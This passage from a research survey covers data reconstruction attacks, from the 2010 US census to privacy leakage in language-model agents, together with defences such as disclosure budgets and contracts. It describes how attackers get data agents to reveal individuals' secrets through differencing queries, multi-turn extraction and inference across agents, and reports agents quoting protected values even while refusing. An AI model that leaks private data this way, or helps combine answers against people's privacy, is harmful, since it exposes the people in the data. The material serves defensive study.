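| Born in Australia, born abroad | 10, 4 | 11, 5 | 16 |
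| Under 40, 40 or over | 5, 9 | 4, 9 | 13 |

The three totals average 14, the right answer, though getting it from so few took some luck. An attacker can make the result more reliable by using more splits. If the errors are independent and every error from −2 to 2 is equally likely, averaging 100 splits would give the right whole number about 99 percent of the time. A census has enough characteristics, and enough ways to group them, to supply the 200 questions this requires.

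This attack recovers true counts rather than records, but someone who has true counts can carry out the differencing and tracker attacks of the 1970s, which the perturbation was supposed to prevent. Keeping the size of the error secret doesn't help much, because errors of any size average out if they are centred on zero.

### Rebuilding the 2010 census

The US Census Bureau attacked its own data. According to *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023), the 2010 census covered 308,745,538 people and collected about 1.5 billion confidential values. From these, the bureau published over 150 billion statistics, or about 100 for every confidential value. An attacker didn't need to submit any queries, because the statistics were already public.

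*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023) describes the attempt in full. The bureau's team used 34 of the published tables, which count people by sex, age, race and ethnicity. Some tables cover census blocks, often a single city block with a few dozen residents, and others cover tracts, which contain many blocks. Software searched for a list of individual records that would produce exactly the published counts.

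Suppose a table for a block with three residents lists a man and a woman, both aged 30 to 34, and a woman aged 60 or 61. If the same table for Asian residents lists only the older woman, and the one for white residents lists the other two, then the tables together reveal each resident's sex, race and age range, but not their exact age. A tract table may give the number of women aged 30, 31 and so on, but not which of them lives in this block. The software has to assign an age that is consistent with the rest of the tract, and that age may be wrong.

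The Census Bureau announced its first reconstruction results in 2019. The reconstructed records matched confidential ones on block, sex, age, race and ethnicity for 46 percent of the population, and for 71 percent if ages could differ by one year.

The full report added a way to tell which records are right without seeing the confidential data. After finding one list of records that fits a block's tables, the software looks for the most different list that also fits. If no other list fits, the first must be correct. This was the case for 70 percent of blocks, home to 97 million people. These blocks are mostly small, averaging about 22 residents, compared with 50 for all inhabited blocks.

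"Correct" here means matching the file from which the bureau made its tables. In 2010 the bureau protected that file by swapping some households' records between areas, so a perfectly reconstructed record could still be wrong about who lived in a block. The report argues that the swapping was too limited to protect people adequately.

### Chance, look-up and the critics

Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022) that the bureau had not compared its 46 percent with what guessing would achieve. They likened this to a clinical trial without a control group.

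Guessing does well because a large block is likely to contain someone of any given age and sex. For a rough calculation, suppose people are equally likely to be any age from 0 to 79 and either sex, which makes 160 combinations. The chance that a randomly chosen combination matches somebody is 6 percent in a block of ten people, 47 percent in a block of 100, and 96 percent in a block of 500. In Ruggles and Van Riper's simulation, random guesses at age and sex matched someone in the block 52.6 percent of the time. Also assigning everybody the block's most common race and ethnicity reduced the match rate to about 41 percent, not far below the bureau's 46 percent.

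The objection is a good one against the 2019 figures but weaker against the full report, because guessing works best in large blocks, while the provably correct reconstructions are mostly of small ones. A guesser also doesn't know which guesses are right, and assigning everyone the most common race in their block fails for people of any other race. The bureau's team reported inferring race and ethnicity with 95 percent accuracy for 3.4 million such people in the perfectly reconstructed blocks.

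In *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (2023), Travis Dick, Cynthia Dwork and other outside researchers ranked reconstructed records by how likely they were to be real. Their attack did significantly better than guesses based only on the population from which the data came.

Krishnamurty Muralidhar and Josep Domingo-Ferrer argued in *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification* (2023) that accurate statistics don't automatically make a database open to reconstruction, and that traditional techniques can prevent it. In their view, the size of the areas for which an agency publishes exact counts matters more than the technique it uses. They also warned against treating a reconstructed record as an identified person, since it has no name attached.

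Simson Garfinkel, who had worked on the 2020 system, replied that differential privacy had been the only realistic choice for that census. The bureau tested alternatives and concluded in its full report that they would either fail to protect people or spoil the data for drawing voting districts. Both sides seem to be right about area size. Publishing figures only for large areas would have prevented much of the reconstruction, but mapmakers want figures for blocks.

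*Escalation of Commitment* (2024) makes a different objection, that for most of the data the "reconstruction" needs only a few published tables and simple arithmetic, as with the race of the three residents above. It adds that the bureau's later publications concentrate on grouped ages, perhaps because exact ages are hard to recover. The description of the attack is fair for many blocks, but the simplicity doesn't make the records any safer, since more people can carry out an attack that needs no special software. The remaining dispute is whether a nameless record that anyone can look up amounts to a disclosure, which depends on how easily someone can attach a name to it.

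### The ban on noise

The bureau added differentially private noise to the 2020 census in large part because of the reconstruction. It added noise to the detailed figures used to draw voting districts, but not to the state totals that determine seats in Congress. Alabama sued to block the method in 2021 and later dropped the case. The last noise-free redistricting data were from 1980 and were much less detailed, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Data Privacy Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026).

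On June 4, 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned noise altogether. Its *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) requires the bureau to prefer "coarsening", which covers rounding, grouping and ranges, and to withhold figures only as a last resort. According to the bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban also covers record swapping and synthetic data, but not statistics already published. The bureau plans to release trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and to finish converting the American Community Survey, its large yearly survey, by 2029.

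The department's stated reason is public confidence. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that a spokesperson said indiscriminate use of noise had cast doubt on the department's statistics, but gave no examples when NPR asked for them. In the same report, John Abowd, who led the move to differential privacy as the bureau's chief scientist, predicted that most mapmakers would find coarsened redistricting data unusable. The Association of Public Data Users expects less privacy, less usable data, or both, in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026). Hart (2026) reports in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* that bureau leaders said in August they were not discontinuing any data products.

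The first visible effect of the order was a delay in the survey's one-year estimates. On August 4, 2026, the Census Bureau left their release date open while it looked for methods that complied with the order. It published them on October 29. Those estimates cover only areas with at least 65,000 people, or 20,000 for a simpler set. The five-year estimates go down to neighbourhoods, where the risk is greater, and on December 4 the Census Bureau said it was working to release them in January 2027. The dispute is not settled, since a new administration could revoke the order before the 2030 census.

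Dinur and Nissim's theorem covers both rounding and noise, although the order distinguishes between them. Coarsening protects people mainly when it leads to fewer figures about larger groups.

Withholding a single figure often fails too, because readers can work it out by subtracting the other published figures from the total. The bureau then has to withhold a second figure to protect the first.

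### What the attackers needed

In the theory, an attacker can ask about any random group as often as necessary. Diffix allowed unlimited questions by design, but selecting random groups took some ingenuity. In the census, the bureau chose the groups, and reconstruction still succeeded because the blocks were small and the tables numerous. The theorem about random groups doesn't cover that case, so the census supports the wider idea that many accurate statistics can determine the data, but doesn't directly test the √*n* threshold.

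A cap on the number of questions would have stopped some of these attacks, but how much a cap protects people depends on how much each answer leaks. In Cohen and Nissim's simulations, a few hundred questions were too few to reconstruct 100 records accurately at Diffix's noise level. A cap of that size would still have let Gadotti and colleagues investigate several people at 32 questions each, and more if they had split the work among several accounts.

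Someone reading the logs might also have noticed Cohen and Nissim's attack, because a bank analyst has no reason to count the clients whose ID, doubled and then raised to the power 0.7, has a small third decimal digit. Gadotti and colleagues recommend keeping records for audit as one of several layers of defence. But Hoffman and Miller's 1970 warning still applies, because an attacker can choose less conspicuous queries, and the splits used against TableBuilder look like ordinary research.

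The researchers who attacked Diffix could check their results against the true data, and the bureau could do the same with the census. A criminal usually can't, and so may not know which reconstructed records are correct. That uncertainty doesn't protect the 97 million people in provably reconstructed blocks, because the published tables are enough to prove the records correct.

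## Leakage measured in language-model agents that answer many questions

Many companies now let staff question their databases through a data agent, a language model that turns a request into database queries, runs them and reports the results. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a differencing attack can succeed against such an agent. A user asks for the total tax paid in all regions, then for the total in all regions except North. North has only one taxpayer, so the difference between the totals is that person's tax. The agent answers both questions because its rules apply to each query separately and don't account for earlier disclosures in the session. The two-ended size limit of the 1970s would have blocked both queries.

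Since 2025, researchers have measured how often agents leak information over a series of answers. Some of their figures count only secrets that someone has to piece together from individually harmless answers. Others mostly count cases where the agent states the secret outright at some point in a long exchange. A check on each message could catch only the outright statements, because a secret that has to be pieced together isn't in any single message.

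### Secrets that only a combination reveals

Wang and colleagues tested two kinds of reconstruction. In one, the user asks a series of permitted questions and combines the answers, as with the taxpayer in North. In the other, the user sets a broad task, and the agent itself chooses the queries and combines the results. Each kind had 25 test cases, which came from applying five versions of the attack to five databases. The team tested four open-source systems and two commercial services, and tried four different models in one of the open-source systems, DB-GPT:

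| System | Model | User combines the answers | Agent combines the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DB-GPT | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44% | 40% |
| DB-GPT | Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 4% |
| DB-GPT | GPT-5.2 | 28% | 8% |
| DB-GPT | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 8% |
| BigQuery | Google's own service | 12% | 12% |
| Databricks Genie | Databricks' own service | 0% | 4% |

The user's reconstructions succeeded in 11 of the 25 cases (44 percent) with DeepSeek-V3.2 and in four (16 percent) with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The cases are not a random sample of possible attacks, and even if they were, zero successes in 25 cases would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 13 percent.

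Wang and colleagues counted any effect that broke the agent's rules as a success, even one confined to a single reply, so a success doesn't necessarily mean that the attacker worked out someone's exact tax. The attacks also took advantage of shared database accounts that can read more than the user is allowed to see, so some successes may have depended as much on loose permissions as on arithmetic.

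Replacing DeepSeek-V3.2 with another model reduced the agent's own reconstructions from 10 to 1 or 2, but reduced the user's reconstructions only from 11 to between 4 and 8. One possible reason is that an agent given the whole task can tell what it is for, whereas a user who does the subtraction privately never has to tell the agent about it.

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, built tests in which no single agent has the secret. In their example, one agent can link customer numbers to names, another has each customer's purchases, and a third has the insurance claims. An attacker who asks all three learns that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test kit. The attacker concludes that John is worried about his heart, which no agent could have disclosed alone. This is only a partial compromise,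 because John might have bought the items for a relative.

The study covers 119 scenarios, with both sensitive and harmless conclusions. When the agents only reasoned step by step before replying, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused just 31 to 39 percent of the sensitive questions, and the attacker succeeded in over 60 percent of the sensitive cases. These rates are close to a worst case, because the attacker started with a correct plan of what to ask each agent. When the agents were prompted to consider what the questioner might want to learn, refusals rose to as much as 97 percent, but harmless tasks succeeded less often.

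To refuse the right question, a model has to recognise that earlier answers have made it dangerous. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SAFENLIDB*, tested this for interfaces that let people query a database in ordinary language. The model receives a rule, such as a ban on connecting students' names with their learning disabilities, along with the history of the exchange. It then has to decide whether the next question would break the rule. Their benchmark, ShieldSQL, has 540 samples with nine types of attack as well as harmless exchanges. Here is how often some of the models made the right decision:

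| Model | Complementary questions | Inference from group figures | Harmless exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 52% | 53% | 57% |
| Llama 3 70B | 56% | 7% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84% | 43% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88% | 47% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 50% | 91% |

In attacks that use complementary questions, the user asks about the people a rule doesn't cover and infers the rest. The larger models usually noticed this, but they missed at least half of the attacks that relied on inference from group figures, which is the oldest problem in the field. Llama 3 70B let through nearly all the harmless exchanges, but also 28 of the 30 attacks based on group figures. Most methods became less accurate as the exchanges grew longer. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current ones may do better. The benchmark tests whether a model recognises combined disclosures, but it doesn't require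 anyone to work out a secret from the answers.

An agent can also leak information through its questions. A research agent may read a company's private documents and then search the web, where the search provider can see every query. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) created 1,001 research tasks, most of which require both private documents and web searches. They gave a second model only the agent's web queries, in order, and had it try to infer the company's secrets.

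In one example, the agent searches twice for the growth in a company's online traffic in 2020. Its next query is about something else but includes the figure 15 percent, which the agent has just found in a private document. No single query links the company to that figure, but an observer who sees all three can guess that the company's traffic grew by 15 percent.

With the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the observer got at least one private fact wholly or partly right in 34.0 percent of runs. Training the agent only to do better research increased leakage, while training that also penalised leaks reduced it to 6.5 percent. A run also counts if a single query gives the fact away, so the 34.0 percent doesn't measure only leaks that come from combining queries. It may also be higher than in ordinary use, because Gurung and colleagues designed the tasks to encourage leaks and, in one part of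 the test, told the observer which private questions to answer.

In TOP-Bench, a 2026 benchmark, the agent combines harmless results from several tools into a sensitive conclusion in its final answer. This and other benchmarks each cover only part of what an agent does. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, surveyed the research and found no benchmark that follows an agent through databases, files, memory and tools under one privacy policy. They considered the two risks with the least protection to be leakage by combination and inference across several sessions.

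Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, propose a way to enforce data-sharing agreements on agents, action by action. They acknowledge the same gap in their design, which doesn't prevent an agent from reaching a forbidden outcome through permitted actions. They say this threat probably matters most, because a planning agent's purpose is to break a goal into permitted steps.

### Secrets that agents state outright

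Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, measured how direct disclosures build up over a conversation. In each of their 485 scenarios from business, finance, healthcare and law, several agents, all using Qwen3-32B, worked on a task that involved confidential information. The researchers tracked one protected value in each scenario and ran the scenario twice with different values, which gave 970 runs of 20 turns each.

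After the first turn, the agents had disclosed an average of 0.020 protected values per run, and after 20 turns the average was 0.321. Since each run tracked a single value, these averages are also the share of runs in which it had come out, about 2 percent at first and 32 percent by the end. They cover what the agents wrote in messages, final answers, logs and other output. The increase was very uneven:

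| Turns | Runs in which the value first came out | Average per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 19 |
| 2–3 | 188 | 94 |
| 4–5 | 16 | 8 |
| 6–10 | 19 | 4 |
| 11–20 | 69 | 7 |

About 60 percent of first disclosures came between turns 1 and 3, and these early disclosures usually revealed the whole value. If secrets usually leaked little by little, disclosures should have increased more steadily over the turns. Slow accumulation may still explain some of the leaks, because in 22 percent of the runs that leaked, the value first came out after turn 10, too late for a ten-turn test to detect.

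When a message asked the agent to confirm something, the reply disclosed the protected value 25.9 percent of the time, compared with 0.9 to 2.7 percent for other types of turn. These figures also include tool calls and shared memory. The researchers scripted the type of each turn in advance, so the peak in turns 2 and 3 may partly reflect where they placed the requests for confirmation.

Ogundoyin and Ikram also checked whether anyone could reconstruct the value from a channel that didn't contain it, from two such channels together, or from what two agents had seen when neither had the value. A model acting as judge flagged 550 of the 179,098 checks, but the researchers reviewed all 550 by hand and confirmed no reconstructions. Most of the flagged cases showed no sign of the true value, and in others one agent already had it.

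This result is compatible with Patil and colleagues' findings because they built their secrets from pieces that fit together, whereas ordinary messages about a task may contain nothing from which someone could derive an account number or a diagnosis. Ogundoyin and Ikram also checked at most two channels or two agents at a time, but the donor example shows that it can take many answers to reveal anything. They say that other scenarios or strategies might produce different results.

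Adding more agents mainly changed who received the secret. The share of scenarios with at least one unauthorized disclosure stayed between 60.6 and 62.8 percent however the researchers arranged the agents. The 32 percent measured over 20 turns was lower at least partly because it counted only what the agents wrote. The share of scenarios in which the secret reached an added agent, however, rose from zero with only the original two agents to as much as 52.2 percent in a hierarchy of seven. The coordinating software mattered even more, with leakage varying by a factor of about 150 between frameworks.

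Plain leaks can also add up when a conversation discloses several separate items. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) counts disclosures of personal details, such as phone numbers and addresses, over ten turns with three older models, GPT-J-6B, Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B. From the second turn onwards, systems that looked up documents before replying disclosed more when the conversation history was kept than when it was cleared.

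Clearing the history reduced disclosures less reliably without the documents. By turn 10, it had reduced them for GPT-J-6B, made little difference for Pythia-6.9B and slightly increased them for Pythia-12B. Much of the late increase came at turns 8 and 10, when the prompts mentioned Enron, a company whose emails are in the models' training data. The wording of a question can therefore affect disclosures as much as the length of the conversation.

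Someone who wants a secret can also adapt each question to the previous answer. Das, Sandler and Fioretto (2025), in *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents*, had one model try to extract a forbidden fact from another in conversations of up to 100 turns. The agent under attack had a task, such as answering questions about an insurance claim or scheduling a job interview, and a person's records, labeled to show which items were appropriate to share.

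The attacker obtained the patient's family medical history in up to 75 percent of conversations about insurance claims, compared with 15 and 55 percent for two earlier methods. In the interview task, where the earlier methods never succeeded, the attacker learned about confidential meetings or other job interviews in 35 to 55 percent of conversations. Each figure comes from only 20 people's records. Success on one version of the insurance task rose from 55 percent with an attacking model of 8 billion parameters to 90 percent with one of 70 billion. When the other party was honest, the agents usually finished within two to five turns and leaked nothing.

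In one of the interview tests, an attacker that worked through a series of smaller goals was most likely to get the secret after 10 to 20 turns, much later than the peak in Ogundoyin and Ikram's scripted conversations. An attacker that only reacted to the latest reply did best at the start. In both cases, the agent disclosed the secret by stating it outright.

Das and colleagues separately tested whether an attacker could infer a patient's mental health condition from clues. In one conversation, the agent mentioned that a patient took sertraline, an antidepressant, and the attacker correctly inferred depression. The attacker needed only that one detail, so this isn't a clear case of combining answers either. The attackers named the right condition for 60 to 70 percent of patients, including any cases in which the agent stated it outright. But they also assigned a condition to every patient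 who didn't have one. As with the census reconstruction, this success rate is hard to judge without knowing how well guessing would have done.

### Refusals and stories that give the secret away

An agent can reveal a secret while refusing to disclose it. Lee and Lee tested nine model configurations, including four Claude models and GPT-6 Astra, whose prompts contained protected values. In 895 trials with adversarial requests, 52 final answers contained a protected value. The model complied with the request in 25 of these answers and refused in the other 27, but quoted the value in its refusal. Three of the nine configurations never leaked a protected value.

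A secret can also influence what a model writes about. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word and asked them to write a short story without mentioning it or hinting at it. A second copy of the model then read two stories with different secrets and picked the one that went with a particular word. Guessing would be right half the time. The secret word itself never appeared in any story, but a model with the word "violin" described an elegant stringed instrument and a bow. In another version, the instructions told the writer to avoid any theme, image or wording that someone might associate with the word:

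| Model | Right choices after "don't reveal" | Right choices after "avoid all associations" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

A score well below 50 percent also means that information leaked, because a reader who knows the pattern can choose the other story. The stricter instruction made most models write about something conspicuously different. When told to hide the word "patience", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about a man who throws a plate at a wall and drives off too fast. Only DeepSeek's score moved close to chance.

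The stricter instruction did make the word much harder to name. With up to 20 guesses, the reader found it in 45 of 210 trials under the ordinary instruction and in two of 210 under the stricter one. But an attacker who only has to choose between a few possibilities doesn't need to name the word from scratch. Holtzman and West give the example of a financial assistant told not to mention its company's lack of capital. In a report on another subject, it may use enough phrases about running out of money for a reader to notice.

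The test detected no leakage from short jokes. Several models told the same few jokes whatever the secret word was, and Claude Opus 4.6 used one joke for 11 of the 15 words. A text that depends less on the secret can reveal less about it, and simulatable denials rely on the same idea.

Each story is a single disclosure, but a reader could combine the evidence from several. If a reader had a 79 percent chance of guessing right on each of five pairs of stories, and the guesses were independent, the majority guess would be right 93 percent of the time. The real gain would probably be smaller, because some words leak much more than others.

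A filter could remove a quoted value from a refusal, and a story can give away a secret that nobody has asked about, so neither kind of leak depends on the denial itself. But the auditor that refused to give the largest of three numbers leaked information by refusing, and no rewording would have prevented that. Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, warns that an agent can likewise learn something when a system denies it access to a tool or file, and pass it on through a later action that the system permits.

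## What the results imply for an agent deciding on its next disclosure

A statistical database receives questions and returns figures, so its designers know what an auditor has to check. An agent may reveal a fact in a message, a search or a click, to someone who never asked about it. Applying the earlier results to agents therefore means deciding what corresponds to each part of the theory:

| In the theory | Agent that queries a database | Agent that handles someone's affairs |
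|---|---|---|
| Question | A request for a figure | Any message, web page or task that leads the agent to act |
| Answer | The figure | Everything the recipient can see, including actions and refusals |
| History | All figures released so far | Everything each recipient has seen, in every session |
| Secret | An entry in a confidential column | Any fact the person would want to keep private |
| Recipient's knowledge | Other details about the people in the data | Anything from medical knowledge to office gossip |

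The results apply exactly to an agent that queries a database. In Wang and colleagues' example, a user asked for the total tax with and without the North region, and Audit Expert would have refused the second total. An administrator could put such an auditor between the agent and the database. The agent would then never receive the refused figure, so it couldn't pass it on or use it in its own calculations. If the agent uses one shared database account, the auditor must also be told which person each query is for.

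The results fit other agents less closely, partly because recipients see more than the reply. Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Only Disclosure*, studied assistants that pair a small model on the user's device with a larger model in the cloud. Only the small model can read the user's private document. To save time, it drafts the next few words, and the large model accepts or replaces them. The researchers hid a six-digit code in the document. The code never appeared in an answer, but in 5 of 48 sessions all six digits reached the cloud in drafts that the large model rejected.

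An agent's actions can also reveal private facts. In *AgentTell*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had agents read a private fact on one website and then do a task on another. In one scenario, a user tells the agent not to share personal details with other websites and asks it to look up their role in a trade union. The agent then registers the user for a community event, either through the union or "without an organization". Both options work, but agents that had read the union's records chose the union in 90.3 percent of sessions. Across 20 scenarios, agents that held a secret revealed it by their choices in 61.1 percent of sessions.

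Free text is harder to audit than numbers. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that books a hotel for someone with diabetes and asks for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. The message never mentions diabetes, but the recipient can easily infer it. An auditor of maximum queries can test a short list of candidate answers, but nobody can list every sentence an agent might write and what each reader might conclude from it.

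An agent may also have to protect secrets that nobody has listed. A database administrator marks certain columns as confidential, but few people mark every fact in their emails that could embarrass them. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) is a benchmark for such secrets that emerge across sessions. Its graders check, for instance, whether an answer ties the user to a sensitive service through a chain of reference codes.

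### A secret with sixteen possible values

Suppose an agent keeps Dodd's diary, which contains an appointment at a hospital with 16 clinics, A to P. The hospital has two buildings, each with two floors of four clinics. A colleague who considers all 16 clinics equally likely asks whether the appointment is in the east building, and then whether it is on the ground floor. The agent answers yes to both, which leaves clinics A, B, C and D. The agent refuses to answer a question if the answer would leave fewer than three possibilities.

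The colleague now asks, "Is it A?" A "no" would leave three clinics, which the rule allows, but a "yes" would leave only one. Here is what two different agents would do:

| True clinic | Agent that checks only the true answer | Agent that checks every possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | Denies | Denies |
| B, C or D | Answers "no" | Denies |

The agent that checks only the true answer denies the question only when the clinic is A, so its denial reveals the secret just as a "yes" would. The agent that checks every possible answer is simulatable, so its denial reveals nothing, but it withholds a safe answer in three cases out of four.

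The colleague would have learned fairly little from the withheld "no". Finding one clinic among 16 takes four bits of information, and an answer that halves the possibilities gives one bit. The first two answers each did that, but the "no" would have ruled out only one clinic in four, which gives about 0.4 bits.

The cautious agent must also refuse every later question that could tell the colleague anything about the clinic. Any yes-or-no question that divides four clinics leaves at most two on at least one side, which the rule forbids.

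### Recording past disclosures

Suppose eight of the 16 clinics take blood samples, two on each floor. Answering "Does the clinic take blood samples?" looks harmless on its own because it leaves eight possibilities, but it leaves only two if the agent has already answered the questions about the building and the floor. An agent that starts each conversation with an empty memory would answer it, and one more question of this kind would identify the clinic.

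Two colleagues could get the same result by asking two questions each and sharing the answers. The agent's record therefore has to cover all sessions and all recipients who might talk to each other. As with a shared database log, the agent then has to refuse some people because of what others have asked. *OCELOT* (Xie and Li, 2026) takes this approach, limiting what recipients, including those who collude, can infer over an agent's whole course of action.

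An agent can also keep track through information-flow control, which labels private data and everything the agent derives from it. The answer about the building would carry the same label as the diary entry. Lahjouji and Colaco compared the available ways of governing agents' use of data and found that only information-flow control covers both leakage by combination and inference across sessions.

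The record can itself become a target. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) treats an agent's accumulated record of its user as the main danger, because outsiders may get into it or the agent may expose it to other services. The paper measures the harm as the share of 24 personal attributes that a model can correctly infer from the record. A log of disclosures can be much smaller than a full memory. For Dodd's appointment, the agent needs to store only which clinics each person could still consider possible.

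Even a complete record leaves out what people know from elsewhere. If D is a children's clinic and the colleague knows that Dodd is an adult, the first two answers left three possibilities, not four. A "no" about clinic A would then leave two, although the agent would count three. To leave recipients with at least three possibilities, an agent should therefore set its own limit above three.

### Deciding without the secret

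Before it opens the diary, an ordinary program can decide whether to deny a question, using only the record and the list of clinics. A language model that already has the diary in its prompt can't reliably do this, even if its instructions say to ignore the appointment. Holtzman and West found no leakage from secret words into stories by models with 3 or 8 billion parameters, but readers picked the right story 83 to 84 percent of the time for models in two families with 12 billion or more. More capable models may therefore be worse at keeping a secret out of their writing.

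Lee and Lee are also cautious about the three model configurations that never leaked in their tests. Every model already had the protected value in its prompt, so the absence of leaks doesn't show that these configurations were unable to disclose it. It is safer to give a model the value only after a separate program has approved the disclosure.

Some tasks mix private and necessary information too thoroughly for that. *Indistinguishable Agents* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2026) instead trains an agent to behave the same way whatever the secret is. The training uses two versions of a user's request that differ only in private details. For example, a person who wants cheap gardening gloves has lost a pension in one version and runs a small side business in the other. A second model receives everything the shop would see, including searches, messages and the shopping cart, and predicts which version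 is true. The agent's reward is its success at the task minus a penalty for evidence that points to the true version.

In tasks where the agent had to talk to the shop's own assistant, an observer model could tell the two versions apart about 90 percent of the time. After the agent was trained, this fell to 52 percent, close to chance, and the agent's task success rose from 58.6 to 83.8 percent. With a rival method that penalised leaks only in search queries, the observer was still right 93 percent of the time, because the agent leaked through its messages.

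This is the closest agents have come to a simulatable denial, but it is only approximate. The small remaining difference can add up, since He and colleagues' upper bound on an observer's advantage grows with the square root of the number of independent sessions. The bound is ten times as high for 100 sessions as for one.

Training can't prevent disclosures that the task requires. If Dodd asks the agent to book a taxi to the hospital, the agent has to tell the taxi company which hospital.

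### Coarser answers

The agent could also answer every question about the appointment with "It's on the ground floor of the east building." No series of questions could then narrow the possibilities to fewer than four clinics. This is the same idea as dividing a database into fixed blocks, and it has the same drawback, because someone who needs to know the clinic can't find out.

The agent has to choose the level of detail without considering the secret. If it named ordinary clinics but gave only the floor for sensitive ones, a vague answer would show that the clinic was sensitive.

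Additional output can also reveal the detail that a coarse answer hides. *TUPLE-Bench* (2026) tests models that score each possible value of a secret, using either 16 detailed values or four broad ones. One test adds a "withhold" option to the 16 and checks whether the scores for those 16 values still identify the true one when a model chooses to withhold. A system that shows recipients only the chosen option avoids this leak.

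In ordinary messages, coarseness often means leaving out the reason for a request. Huang and colleagues suggest that the agent booking the hotel could ask whether the room has a refrigerator without mentioning medical supplies.

### Disclosure budgets

If a limit on total disclosure is fixed in advance, the agent doesn't have to judge each answer's safety afresh, but someone still has to measure what each answer reveals. Of the systems described here, Yuan and colleagues' has the strongest guarantee. It sends the cloud only the text of the answer so far, never rejected drafts, and limits how far the private document can shift the answer from what the cloud's model would have produced without the document. The limit is in nats, which are about 1.44 bits each.

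A random six-digit code contains 13.8 nats. With a budget of 4 nats for an answer, the cloud's chance of guessing the code is at most 34 percent, compared with one in a million before the answer. Budgets add up across answers, so after four answers the total of 16 nats exceeds the information in the code, and the guarantee no longer limits the cloud's chance of guessing it. For Dodd's clinic, this would happen after one answer, because a choice among 16 possibilities contains only 2.8 nats.

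The budget also limits how useful the system is. On school mathematics problems where the cloud model couldn't see the numbers, an unlimited budget raised accuracy from 41 to 83 percent for the smaller of two local models. These answers used 52 to 72 nats on average, depending on the setup. With budgets of 16 nats or less, accuracy stayed close to what the cloud model achieved without the numbers.

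*PLANTWIN* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler budget for agents that plan work on private files. The files stay on the user's computer, and a model in the cloud sees only abstract descriptions of them. Saying that a file contains code uses 0.5 units of that file's budget, saying that it handles user logins uses 2, and revealing a link to another file uses 3. A local program keeps a total for each file and refuses to release anything that would exceed the file's budget.

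The amount of the budget that each detail uses is an estimate of how much it helps to identify a file, and Yu and colleagues don't present it as a formal guarantee. They show why the total matters. Without budgets, an attacker who knew the general type of a file could pick it out from 15 candidates 33.5 percent of the time. When the description included all the details, the attacker succeeded 94.1 percent of the time.

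They then ran 58 tasks in a row without resetting the budgets. A single task used about 61 percent of the available budget on average, but by the end the tasks had exhausted the budgets in all ten areas of work. Average plan quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.773 to 0.767, but in coding tasks, which often reused the same files, it fell from 0.753 to 0.520. The system excluded eight files or other items completely. In a separate test, cutting every budget to a quarter reduced plan quality from 0.801 to 0.513.

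PlanTwin deducts nothing from the disclosure budget for a refusal, on the grounds that a refusal releases no new information. That is true only if the cloud model could have predicted the refusal. Describing a file's contents uses 1 unit of the budget for each type of content, so a refusal could indicate that the file has many types.

### Contracts on how recipients use a disclosure

A budget limits how much a recipient learns, but not what happens to the information afterwards. *MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) attaches a contract to each message between agents. The contract names the recipient and the purpose, lists the permitted contents, sets an expiry time, and states whether the recipient may forward or store the message. A separate program checks every later use.

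In one example, one agent knows why someone is unavailable, but another agent arranging a meeting needs only a suitable time. The application supplies several possible messages, from a full explanation to the bare time, and the system sends the least revealing one that is good enough. Similarly, a contract could let a taxi company's booking agent learn which clinic Dodd is visiting for one journey and forbid it to tell anyone else. The checks apply only within the system, so they can't prevent the driver from mentioning the clinic.

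Xu and colleagues tested the system on 200 scenarios with each of three small models. Without protection, the most successful of five attackers guessed the secret 32.6 percentage points more often from the agents' internal traffic than from the public result alone. Contracts reduced this gain to 3.5 points. Task success rose from 37.3 to 56.7 percent, possibly because small models perform better with short messages.

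Without contracts, 99.9 percent of attempts to forward, log, store or later retrieve messages against the rules succeeded. When the same messages had contracts, 0.4 percent of these attempts succeeded, and 99.6 percent of legitimate messages still got through.

Another version keeps a running total of how much the messages have raised the estimated risk that someone could infer the secret, and blocks any message that would take this total over a budget:

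| Budget | Tasks completed | Best attacker's gain | Cases where the system abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42.1% | 1.2 points | 24.6% |
| 0.2 | 49.2% | 2.1 points | 17.1% |
| 0.5 | 54.8% | 3.5 points | 9.4% |
| 1.0 | 56.7% | 4.8 points | 5.2% |
| 2.0 | 56.5% | 6.2 points | 4.7% |

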